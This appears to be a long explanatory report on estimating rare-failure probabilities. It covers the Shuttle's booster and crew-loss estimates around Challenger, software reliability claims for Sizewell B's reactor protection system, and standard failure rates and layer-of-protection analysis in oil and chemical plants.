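Two outside estimates of the chance of losing a crew depended heavily on the choice of evidence. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that the consultancy J. H. Wiggins put the chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and that Weatherwax put it at 1 in 35. A longer version of the paper adds that Wiggins relied on engineering judgement. Weatherwax, who reviewed the estimates for nuclear-powered missions in 1983, took a similar approach but relied more on failure data.

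On 28 January 1986, in unusually cold weather, an O-ring failed in Challenger's right booster. Flame reached the external tank, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. It was the Shuttle's 25th flight. Each joint had a second ring as a backup, but cold stiffens both rings, so this was also a common-cause failure.

The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, who was responsible for protecting people on the ground from errant rockets, had reviewed earlier flights and counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, thought this rate was too high for mature rockets because it included the first flights of new designs, when engineers were still finding mistakes. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he suggested 1 in 50 instead. He thought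 special care over parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time.

These rates are for a single rocket. The Shuttle used two, so its risk from booster failure was twice as high. The table gives all the estimates on the same basis, along with the chance of at least one such failure in 25 flights that each estimate implies.

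| Estimate | Event | Chance per Shuttle flight | Chance in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson Space Center | Booster failure | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Wiggins | Loss of crew | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% to 2.5% |
| Feynman, with special care | Booster failure | 1 in 50 | 40% |
| Weatherwax | Loss of crew | 1 in 35 | 52% |
| Feynman, mature rockets | Booster failure | 1 in 25 | 64% |
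| Range safety officer's full record | Booster failure | 1 in 12 | 88% |

One accident is too little data to determine which of the last four rows is best, but it is strong evidence against the first row, which gives a 1 in 4,000 chance of a booster failure within 25 flights.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 was also suspect because it was used for three different risks. Feynman found managers using it for the loss of the whole Shuttle and for the failure of its main engines, while Johnson used it for the boosters. Either the boosters or the engines could destroy the Shuttle, so its risk of loss had to be higher than the risk from either one alone, and the three figures could not all be right. NASA's estimate was also inconsistent, since the Los Angeles Times reported in *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* that a senior Shuttle official later gave the agency's estimate before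 the accident as 1 in 10,000.

In NASA's tests, the shuttle's engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, equivalent to 500 missions, and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that period. Feynman allowed for the improvement and guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. That gives a failure probability of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers had not solved. The engine's manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, and NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300. NASA management's figure of 1 in 100,000 was more than 300 times lower than the Marshall estimate.

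### NASA's reasons for setting the record aside

Feynman quotes a February 1985 document on the safety of plutonium-powered missions in which Johnson Space Center gave its reasons. The Center argued that the failures in the record were of uncrewed rockets, while the Shuttle carried people, so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". It added that crewed programmes had been so successful that NASA had come to rely on engineering judgement for them instead of numerical probabilities.

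Feynman asked whether the quoted phrase meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noted that NASA was citing history as a reason not to use it. If engineering judgement was to replace statistics, he argued, somebody had to explain why the engineers put the probability of failure at about 1 in 100, a thousand times the managers' figure.

NASA's earlier crewed missions also provided no evidence about how often large solid boosters fail, because no American crew had flown on them before the Shuttle. The relevant crewed record was the Shuttle's 24 flights before the Challenger accident, which used 48 boosters with no booster failure. By the rule of three, this record supports an upper bound of 1 in 16 per booster. Supporting 1 in 100,000 per flight would have taken 300,000 flights without a failure.

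The claim that crewed vehicles differ was still reasonable. The range safety officer's count was surrogate data, and NASA selected and inspected parts more carefully than the builders of many early rockets did. But justifying a lower failure rate on those grounds requires an estimate of how much that care reduces it. Feynman allowed a factor of two or somewhat more. Getting from his figure for mature rockets to NASA's would take a factor of 2,000, and nobody offered evidence for an effect of that size.

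The Shuttle's later record suggests that care reduced the failure rate by more than a factor of two. The programme flew 270 boosters on 135 flights, and one failed. That rate, 1 in 270, is about a tenth of the rate in the range safety officer's full count, and it lies between the 1 in 100 that Feynman thought achievable and the 1 in 1,000 that he thought was not. The comparison makes the original design look more reliable than it was, since 220 of the boosters flew after NASA had redesigned the joints. The true rate is also very uncertain, because a single failure is consistent with anything from about 1 in 60 to 1 in 5,000.

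Engineering judgement can mistake a warning for a safety margin, as it did with the O-rings. Hot gas had eroded rings on several earlier flights, on one of them to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. Officials described this as "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were never designed to erode. If a crack runs a third of the way through a bridge beam under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. NASA had a formula for predicting the erosion, but some of the measurements it had used to fit the formula were twice the predicted value and others were half.

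In safety-case terms, each eroded ring was a precursor. NASA counted those flights as successes, as a simple tally of failures would. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite work by Kaplan showing that a Bayesian analysis of the Shuttle's near misses could have indicated a much higher failure probability before the accident. Such an analysis still requires somebody to judge how close each near miss came to disaster, which was hard here because nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight.

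### The risk in hindsight

After Challenger, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, audited NASA's risk assessment methods. Its *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) called those methods largely qualitative. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that the panel also found the earlier probabilities to be almost entirely subjective, although NASA had engineering analyses and test data it could have used.

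NASA also had to pay for an independent risk assessment before it could launch Galileo. The assessment put the median probability of failure during ascent at 1 in 78, but still found that the plutonium posed little risk to the public. The case for launching therefore did not depend on a reliable booster in the way the earlier optimism might suggest.

Estimates became more favourable in the years after the Challenger accident. Benjamin and colleagues list 1 in 131 from a 1995 study and 1 in 234 from an unpublished 1998 study, both of limited scope. In February 2003 the orbiter Columbia broke up on re-entry because insulating foam from the external tank had punctured the leading edge of its wing during launch. Full-scope models made between 2003 and 2010 gave estimates between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90.

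Teri Hamlin of Johnson Space Center and colleagues then used NASA's latest model, and everything engineers had learned in 30 years, to calculate the risk of the Shuttle's design at several past milestones. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk fell in steps, but hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The large reductions came after accidents had exposed those causes.

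Published accounts put the risk on the first flight at either 1 in 12 or 1 in 9. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) cites Hamlin's conference paper for the 1 in 12, and for 1 in 90 on one of the last flights. The 1 in 9 comes from an internal NASA study that the newspaper Florida Today described in February 2011, seven months before Hamlin presented the paper. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays the newspaper's story, which gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. By either account, the engineers' 1 in 100 was too low by a factor of about ten, and the managers' 1 in 100,000 by a factor of about 10,000.

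The risk could also rise. Benjamin and colleagues describe how NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam in the late 1990s. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the calculated risk of losing a crew rose by about 80%. By then the Shuttle had flown safely dozens of times since Challenger, but mostly with foam applied using Freon.

In 1983, Weatherwax came within a factor of four of the Shuttle's real risk, mostly by looking at how often rockets fail, although the programme's manager, John Shannon, later told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" what the risk was. Doubling the failure rate from the range safety officer's full record, to account for two boosters, gives 1 in 12, the same as Hamlin's model. The match is partly luck, since much of the risk in the model comes from foam and other causes unrelated to the boosters.

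The hindsight figure of 1 in 10 per flight is an estimate. At that rate, NASA should have expected two or three losses in the first 25 flights, and it had one. The chance of one loss or none was 27%, so the record is consistent with 1 in 10, but also with 1 in 35. The 1 in 10 figure depends on a model whose builders already knew which parts had failed, and that knowledge can easily make those failures look more likely than they were.

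### A multiplier for unknown risks

Benjamin and colleagues used the same work to ask how much a good risk assessment would have missed. They define a multiplier, which we can call K:

actual risk when a system enters service = K × risk from causes that the analysts understand

For the Shuttle, they took Hamlin's results as the actual risk. They then recalculated the risk as if neither accident had happened, using the much lower probabilities that NASA assigned to booster failure and debris strikes at the end of the programme. Hamlin's figure was about five times the recalculated one just before Challenger's last flight, and about three times by the 87th flight.

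The second calculation is the weak point because it assumes that an analyst in 1986 would have given boosters roughly the same failure probability that NASA gave them after redesigning the joints. An analyst who relied on the launch record would have started with a much higher probability, which would have made the multiplier smaller. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that engineers knew before the accidents that cold could impair O-rings and that foam could damage the orbiter, so they call these risks underappreciated rather than unknown.

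Benjamin and colleagues made a similar comparison for nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents came within the first 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate, so they estimate that the actual rate was 4 to 10 times the prediction.

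Three accidents are too few to justify such a narrow range. If the prediction had been right, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents by 2012. A 90% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from about 1 to about 10. The range's upper figure of 10 also comes from a period chosen to end soon after an accident, which inflates the estimated rate. Counting Fukushima's core melts separately would give five events and a multiplier of nearly 7. The comparison also applies a study of two American plants to reactors of many designs, including Chernobyl's. The record suggests that the prediction was too low but does not show by how much.

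The study's omissions are more informative. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments misled the operators, and at Chernobyl the operators took dangerous actions that risk models of the time did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known type of risk. One such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the original prediction, which suggests that the analysts estimated the risk from the causes they listed reasonably well but left out other causes.

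Benjamin and colleagues examined a larger sample of 19 rocket launch systems, 15 of which had flown at least five times by 1999. In the first five launches of each of those 15 systems, 21 of 75 launches failed, or 28%. The failure rate over all launches of the 19 systems was about 7%. The multiplier varied with how the rocket was developed. They put it at about 10 for the Soviet Soyuz family, which was developed in a great hurry, and about 3 for the American Atlas. It was about 1 for Delta, because the rocket's predecessor had already exposed most of the faults.

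Many of these faults never appear in tables of component failure rates. In 1999 somebody preparing a Titan rocket for launch typed a zero instead of a one when entering a constant in its flight software, and several checks missed the error. The rocket's upper stage tumbled and left a military satellite in a useless orbit. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, by Williams, Ross and Nieberding, reviews more than 50 failures and other serious incidents and concludes that human mistakes of this kind were the main root cause. It attributes much of the optimism in the Shuttle's risk assessments to the neglect of such mistakes.

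Benjamin and colleagues derive a guide for adjusting calculated risk from all this. A team that works without time pressure and uses familiar technology should double its calculated risk. If the technology is new, the schedule is tight and cost matters as much as safety, it should multiply the risk by five, or by ten in extreme cases. After 125 flights, a system whose risk has levelled off needs no multiplier. These are rough values from a few programmes, and choosing between them means asking managers to admit that they are putting cost before safety.

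The guide is also meant for thorough risk assessments, and Benjamin and colleagues warn against applying it to a study that knowingly omits important risks. Five times NASA's 1 in 100,000 is only 1 in 20,000, so the multiplier would not have corrected the estimate.

### The first flight of a new rocket

NASA analysts now have a method that starts from the launch record. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018), Cross and Vesely collected the first two flights of each new or substantially changed American rocket since 1980, excluding rockets from inexperienced developers. Of 151 launches, 15 failed, which gives an average of 1 in 10, with a 90% confidence range from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7.

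They then adjust for complexity by counting failures part by part. For example, one of the 161 solid motors flown on these early launches failed. For an imaginary rocket with five liquid engines and two solid motors, the combined failure probability is 13.4%, or about 1 in 7.5.

In the last step, a team that has tested thoroughly, or that uses engines with a good record, may take credit for up to ten successful flights, as if its rocket had already made them. In the worked example, credit for the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and some of the steering equipment lowers the estimate from 13.4% to 8.9%. Full credit would lower it to 1 in 75, or about 1.3%. This is a more disciplined form of NASA's 1985 argument. Judgement can still lower the estimate drawn from past launches, but by a factor of ten at most, and the team has to justify the credit for each part.

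The size of that credit is open to question. In this method, a single successful flight cuts the estimate from 13.4% to 7.0%. A beta prior allows a drop that large only if it carries the weight of about one launch, so the method gives the history of 151 launches little more weight than one new flight. One success is weak evidence, because a rocket with a 13.4% chance of failing will still succeed 87% of the time. Cross and Vesely also pooled first and second flights because their failure histories looked similar, which is hard to reconcile with a risk that nearly halves between the two.

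US law now requires commercial launch companies to use the launch record too. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses their launches, needs a failure probability to work out the danger to people on the ground. Under section 450.131 of its rules, a company whose vehicle has flown fewer than twice must take account of all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". This requirement carries over from an older rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Probability of failure analysis*, which applied until 10 March 2026.

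Because the phrase "similar circumstances" is open to dispute, a company could still argue that its rocket is unlike those that failed. It would then have to say which rockets are comparable and use their record. Once a vehicle has flown twice, the estimate must use data from the vehicle's own flights, including any mishap or anomaly, in a statistically valid way. Under such a rule, NASA could not have counted a flight with eroded O-rings as simply a success.

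## Software protection at Sizewell B: limits of testing and expert confidence

Nuclear Electric, the company building the Sizewell B reactor on England's east coast, had no useful record of past failures from which to estimate the reliability of the reactor's main shutdown system. The system ran on new software, and one program's failures are poor evidence of the faults in another. The reactor started up in 1995, after years of argument about how reliable the company could claim the system to be.

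Sizewell B had two protection systems, each of which shut down the reactor or started emergency equipment if a plant measurement went outside set limits. Betts and Welbourne (1992) describe four parallel channels in each system, any two of which could trigger an action. Only the primary system used computers. The minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults, but the secondary only against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989), so the reactor would depend on the software alone if a rare fault occurred.

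According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then Britain's nuclear regulator, would not let the software operate until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectors also met regulators from the United States, Canada and France who had already assessed computer-based safety systems (Hansard, 1992).

### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000

The primary system was originally required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) explains how that figure changed. Nuclear experts examined how the developers had produced the software, how it had performed in tests and what an analysis of the finished code had found, but they could not agree that this evidence supported 1 in 10,000 with enough confidence. Analysts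 then reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the secondary system.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, or ONR, is now Britain's nuclear regulator. A guide for its inspectors, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), gives the typical arithmetic for the two systems together:

1 in 1,000 (primary) × 1 in 10,000 (secondary) = 1 in 10 million

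Multiplying the figures assumes that the two systems fail independently. ONR notes that the justification relied on the secondary system being simple and built from hardware. Rare faults had no second figure to multiply by, but they also need less protection. For example, if a fault occurs once in 10,000 years and the primary system fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the two coincide once in 10 million years.

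The inspectorate accepted the figure of 1 in 1,000 before statistical testing had confirmed it, relying mainly on the quality of the development process and an extensive analysis of the code. An earlier edition of the guide, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), mentions that the independent checkers used MALPAS, a tool that examines a program's logic without running it. Testers put the software through a large sample of realistic simulated demands only after the reactor had its licence. Bishop and colleagues report that the results supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

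The test sample probably contained a few thousand demands. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe 43,667 demands as an order of magnitude more than was feasible at Sizewell B. A few thousand is also consistent with the about 4,600 failure-free demands needed to support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per demand with 99% confidence.

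There is too little operating experience to check the figure. If the reactor had needed its protection system once a year since 1995, there would have been about 30 real demands by now. Even with no failures, that record would support an upper bound of only about 1 in 10 on the probability of failure per demand.

### Why software is harder to test

Two pumps of the same design usually wear out at different times, so one still works when the other breaks. Software does not wear out. Bishop and Bloomfield (1995) point out in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* that all its faults are design faults. Every copy of a program contains these faults from the start, so if four channels run the same program and receive the same readings, they all produce the same error. Voting between channels protects against a broken sensor or processor, but not against a programming error. The relays at Kahl had a similar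 weakness because they all had the same badly baked coating.

Bishop and colleagues argue that a program can have a failure probability because nobody knows in advance which inputs will trigger a fault or when they will occur. They are replying to some software specialists who used to argue that it cannot have one, because it either handles a given input correctly or it doesn't. The failure probability depends on how people use the program as well as on the code, so a different mix of inputs can change it radically.

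For this reason, testers have to choose their test cases at random, in the proportions that the plant would produce. ONR also expects every test to start with the system in the same state. Testers also need a reliable way to judge whether each response was correct, and a specification can mislead them. Aviation specialists told the ATLAS Consortium, a group of consultants that ONR hired to study software in risk models, that they knew of no certified jet airliner destroyed since 1992 because its software departed from its requirements. But in some accidents, including those of the Boeing 737 Max, the software did what its requirements specified and the requirements were unsafe. Testers who checked the software against those requirements would have judged the dangerous behaviour correct.

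Even perfect tests have a limit, which Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software reliability researchers at City University in London, set out in 1993. Suppose we know nothing about a program's failure rate beforehand, and it then runs for *t* hours without failing. A Bayesian calculation gives

chance of running for another *s* hours without failing = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For a 99.9% chance, it would first need almost a million hours of failure-free testing.

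Some flight-critical aircraft systems must fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need more than 300 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as a careful development process or experience with similar programs, could not come close to making up the difference. Bishop and colleagues think the figures for Sizewell B were modest enough to support, but they mention some railway signalling systems that must fail no more than once in a trillion hours.

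### The worst case behind an expert's confidence

Nobody at Sizewell B stated how confident the inspectors were in the figure of 1 in 1,000, or how confident they had to be. Bishop and colleagues recall that the reasoning at one stage seemed to be roughly that the assessors were reasonably confident the software was better than 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as the true value. Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is valid.

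Suppose an expert believes that the failure probability is below *p*, with doubt *x*, and can tell us nothing more. A share 1 − *x* of the expert's belief then lies somewhere between 0 and *p*, and the remaining share *x* lies somewhere between *p* and 1. The chance of failure on the next demand is the average over all this belief. It is highest if each share sits at the upper end of its range, so that the system either fails with probability *p* or always fails:

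worst-case failure probability = (1 − *x*) × *p* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *p* − *xp*

The expert's doubt matters as much as the claim itself. If an expert is 99% sure that a system's failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, the worst-case failure probability is about 0.0101, or roughly 1 in 100. To support a claim of 1 in 1,000, *x* + 0.0001 − 0.0001*x* must be no more than 0.001, where *x* is the expert's doubt. This limits *x* to about 0.0009, so the expert has to be about 99.91% sure.

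The nine confident specialists in the experiment by Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright were about 90% sure that the probability of failure was no higher than 1 in 100. The worst case consistent with that confidence is a failure probability of 0.109, about eleven times the average their answers implied.

One objection is that this rule is far too pessimistic, because an engineer who has some doubt about a carefully built system does not mean that it might fail every time. Bishop and colleagues agree that the rule is too conservative to be practical on its own. They combine it with test results, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one test.

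After *n* demands without a failure, the expert's remaining doubt does the most damage if it sits at a failure probability slightly above 1/*n*. If the system were much worse than that, it would probably have failed already, and if it were much better, it would add little risk. When *x* is small, the doubt adds roughly *x*/(2.7*n*) to *p*. Bishop and colleagues give these worst-case values for an expert who believes that the failure probability is below 0.0005:

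| Demands without a failure | Expert 90% sure | Expert 95% sure | Expert 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0505 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0268 | 0.0133 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00069 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

The values never fall below 0.0005, however long the record, because the worst case assumes that if the expert is right, the probability of failure is exactly 0.0005. Bishop and colleagues consider this too pessimistic as well. They suggest that the expert could also state a probability that the program has no faults, which might be reasonable if the program is simple and its designers have proved parts of it correct. An expert who is 95% sure that the probability of failure is no higher than 0.0005, and who gives the program a 50% chance of having no faults, could use 0.00042 after 100 successful demands and 0.00019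 after 1,000.

With test results included, the method can support a claim after surprisingly few tests. If an expert is 90% sure that the software at Sizewell B fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, about 45 demands without a failure would be enough to support a figure of 1 in 1,000, even in the worst case. An expert who was only 50% sure would need about 310, and the flat prior would require about 1,000. The first expert's confidence therefore replaces about 950 tests, so the result depends on whether that confidence is justified.

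A more serious objection is that the confidence is itself a guess. A well-calibrated expert who is 99.91% sure of each judgement will be wrong about 9 times in 10,000. Nobody has made 10,000 such judgements about protection software, so we cannot check whether any expert is that well calibrated. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that people are very poor at estimating extreme probabilities.

Littlewood and Povyakalo, who face the same objection to a related method, suggest working backwards by calculating the most doubt a claim allows, then asking whether anyone could justify having so little. This is a better use of the mathematics because nobody has to produce a reliable number for their doubt. At Sizewell B, it would have shown that "reasonably confident" was not enough without test results.

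### Two channels that may fail together

Engineers often try to avoid extreme reliability claims for one program by using two. Littlewood and Povyakalo discussed a real example with people involved in licensing a protection system with two software channels, either of which could do the job alone. The system was allowed to fail on no more than 1 demand in a million. The engineers claimed a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands for one channel and 1 in 100 for the other, and multiplied them to get 1 in a million. They accepted that the channels might not be completely independent, but thought both figures were cautious enough to compensate.

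Experiments in the 1980s had shown why this was risky. Programs written by separate teams to do the same job tended to fail together more often than they would by chance. One explanation is that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. If the teams used sufficiently different methods, their programs might fail together less often than by chance, but nobody could be certain that this was true in a particular case.

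Littlewood and Povyakalo therefore ask for the assessor's doubt, *d*, that the channels are "not worse than independence". If *a* and *b* are the failure probabilities of the better and worse channels, both cannot fail together more often than the better one fails alone. This gives

worst-case probability that both fail = (1 − *d*) × *ab* + *d* × *a*

With 10% doubt, the engineers' figures give about 11 in a million, eleven times what the requirement allowed. Testing could bring the worst case closer to the required limit but not down to it, because the worst case always stays above the product of the two figures, which was exactly the limit of 1 in a million.

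A safety margin makes the claim possible. If one channel fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the other on 1 in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives a figure ten times lower than the required failure rate. An assessor with 10% doubt would then need to see 43,667 demands without a failure of the whole system, and one with 1% doubt would need 1,055. Testing the system without any assumptions about its channels would take about three million demands, even at 95% confidence.

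The same formula applies to Sizewell B's two protection systems. With 1% doubt about their independence, the worst-case probability that both fail is about 1.1 in a million, eleven times the target. To keep it within twice the target, the doubt must be no more than about 1 in 1,000. Doubt this small is easier to believe for a computer and a simple hardware system than for two computers, but it is still a strong claim, because even very different systems can share a power supply or a maintenance team.

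There is little evidence about how large *d* should be. Some engineers and regulators told Littlewood and Povyakalo that they were, for example, 90% confident that two channels would fail independently. In one of the 1980s experiments, a statistical test found no sign that 139 of 162 pairs of programs failed together more often than independent programs would, which suggests a doubt of about 14%. But such a test can easily miss a shared weakness when failures are few, and the programs were not written to safety-critical standards. Littlewood and Povyakalo would like operators to record every time one channel disagrees with the others, but they knew of no published data of this kind.

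An assessor could also calculate how much doubt the assessments of earlier licensed systems would have allowed, then use the smallest value for a new system. This would make the new assessment at least as strict as the old ones, but it would not show that the old ones were strict enough, since the earlier protection systems may also have had too few demands to reveal a problem.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

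These calculations can themselves be mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered this problem in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper that used the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as its main example. They separate the risk into two parts:

risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance the argument is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

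The second part can easily be larger than the first, as it was for the imaginary safeguard whose 30,000 tests might have missed the conditions of a real emergency. Lowering the risk calculated in the first part would then make almost no difference to the total. The worst-case rule has the same form, but it assumes the system always fails if the expert is wrong.

Both numbers in the second part of the formula are guesses, and a determined critic could use them to dismiss any claim of very low risk. A flaw may also leave the risk unchanged or make the estimate too high. The formula is most useful as a reason to look for errors rather than refine the calculation.

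In 1995, Bishop and Bloomfield recommended guarding against flawed arguments by supporting important claims with two chains of argument, each sufficient alone and with no assumptions in common. If each had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the errors were independent, both would be flawed in one case in 10,000. But arguments can share a weakness, just as channels can. If one team tests a program and another analyses its code, but both use the same faulty specification, they may not notice the fault.

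### How British regulators treat software now

ONR requires the developer of a computer-based safety system to show that it produced the system to a high standard, and requires an independent team to examine the finished product. If that team finds many faults, the company must correct them, re-examine its development process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. This rule is stricter than the one EPRI wanted for scram systems, under which a corrected fault would no longer count.

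The 2023 guide, like the 2008 edition, treats 1 in 10,000 as the best failure probability that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. It allows for a lower figure if software engineering improves. Without a detailed justification, a company can generally claim no better than about 3 in 10. ONR strongly recommends statistical testing, and supporting 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. Such testing is more practical than it was in the 1990s. Littlewood and Povyakalo mention a proposal for 50,000 test cases for the EPR, the reactor design under construction at Hinkley Point C.

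When a plant needs more protection than one computer system can provide, ONR expects a simple hardware system as the second barrier, as at Sizewell B. It may accept two different computer systems as a special case, but says showing that they are independent "remains an open question despite significant research". ONR (2026) began consulting in July on a revision of its broader safety principles, including those for programmable safety systems. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

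Risk analysts normally use best estimates for pumps and valves, but often a deliberately cautious limit for software. Software can then appear to dominate the plant's risk simply because its figure is more pessimistic. The ATLAS Consortium reviewed 52 documents and held two workshops in 2022, but found no accepted way to produce a best estimate for software.

Where there are enough test results, the consortium suggests using the failure probability supported at 50% confidence. About 46,000 tests without a failure support a probability of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, but about 1 in 66,000 at 50%. The average, assuming a flat prior, is about 1 in 46,000, which is higher than the 50% value, as with Lellouche's figures for scram systems. ONR's control-system inspectors agreed that risk models needed better estimates, but they worried that companies might then use the lower numbers to justify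 weaker software elsewhere in the safety case.

The analysts also disagreed about whether the model should always assume that a software failure disables every redundant channel. Some pointed to real cases in which only one channel had failed. The consortium still recommended assuming a shared failure in most cases. This is the safer assumption without good data, because identical programs may receive identical inputs in an emergency even if they usually don't.

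Aviation avoids these disputes by leaving software failure rates out of its final risk figures. Its main software standard, DO-178C, sets requirements for the development process and states that meeting them does not imply a particular failure rate. Analysts may still try values such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 to see how reliable the software needs to be. Omitting the rate from the final figures avoids a number that nobody can support, but it also leaves software failures out of the calculated risk of the whole aircraft.

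## Oil wells and chemical plants: standard failure rates and blowout preventers

Oil and chemical companies assign a failure rate to almost every safeguard, unlike aircraft makers, who don't assign one to their software. Engineers usually take the rate from an industry-wide table or a standard.

*Safety Case Management in the United Kingdom Offshore Industry* (Stanley, 2026) describes how analysts estimate how often leaks will occur on British oil platforms. They divide the equipment into sections that valves can isolate, count the vessels, pipes and fittings in each section, and multiply each count by a generic frequency, which is how often that type of item has leaked across the industry. Operators also set a target failure rate for each safeguard. For an emergency shutdown system, the target might be 1 failure in 1,000 demands.

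### A factor of ten for each safeguard

Chemical companies often use a simpler calculation called layer of protection analysis. Analysts estimate how often something will go wrong, then divide that frequency by a fixed credit for each independent safeguard, often ten. The credit is usually ten for an operator who hears an alarm and has enough time to respond, and may be a hundred for a well-maintained relief valve.

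The credit for an automatic trip depends on its safety integrity level. The international standard IEC 61508 defines these levels for electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. The levels below are for safeguards that are called on no more than about once a year.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
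| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a chemical reactor will burst if its cooling fails and nothing else intervenes. The cooling fails about once in ten years, and the company will tolerate one burst in 100,000 years. An alarm and a relief valve bring the frequency down to once in 10,000 years, which is still ten times too high. The company therefore adds a trip that cuts off the feed, and specifies level 1:

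1/10 per year × 1/10 (alarm) × 1/100 (relief valve) × 1/10 (trip) = 1 in 100,000 per year

The trip's failure probability starts as a requirement, set to close the gap between the company's target and its existing protection. Engineers then have to show that the trip can meet it, usually by calculating the trip's failure probability from component failure rates and test intervals.

About 30 demands without a failure would support a factor of ten, but multiplying several such factors can produce a number that no record could support. If each of the three credits is three times too generous, the reactor will burst 27 times as often as calculated, or about once in 3,700 years. If the alarm and the trip rely on the same thermometer, the company should count them as one safeguard, and the calculated frequency goes back up to once in 10,000 years. Stanley reports that British analysts may allow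 for shared causes within one barrier but leave out those that affect several barriers.

### Small leaks and large accidents

Keith Miller, a British safety consultant, worked with these risk models for ten years before he gave them up. In *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* (2018), he argues that the leaks in the tables are mostly unlike those that start major accidents. Nearly all the entries are small "weeps and seeps" from worn valve seals, ageing gaskets or pitting corrosion. Major accidents usually start with a large leak, often the full width of a pipe, and these leaks have other causes, such as brittle fracture, excess pressure or a mistake in reconnecting equipment.

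Even the best databases contain at most one or two large leaks in some categories. One event is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 40 times lower than the observed rate to nearly 6 times higher. Analysts therefore usually fit a curve to leaks of all sizes and use it to estimate how often large ones occur. This is reasonable if large leaks are small ones that grew, as some corrosion leaks may be. It is less reasonable if large leaks have different causes, because data on worn seals can't be used to estimate how often workers reconnect equipment wrongly.

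Miller's example is Piper Alpha, where gas escaped from a flange. Workers had removed a relief valve for maintenance and left a loosely fitting cover over the opening, and the next shift did not know. The flange had not failed, so counting the flanges on a platform gives little idea of how often such leaks will happen. Miller adds that some companies have welded joints to lower their calculated risk, although flanges make equipment easier to isolate and inspect.

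Miller (2019) says in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP* that generic data are usually defended as "the best that can be achieved". Two better arguments are that a shared table makes it harder for a company to choose a favourable number, and that pooled records are a sound basis for estimating routine failures. Some analysts accept that the absolute figures are unreliable but use them to compare designs, expecting the errors to cancel. Miller replies that different designs usually depend on different assumptions, whose errors need not cancel.

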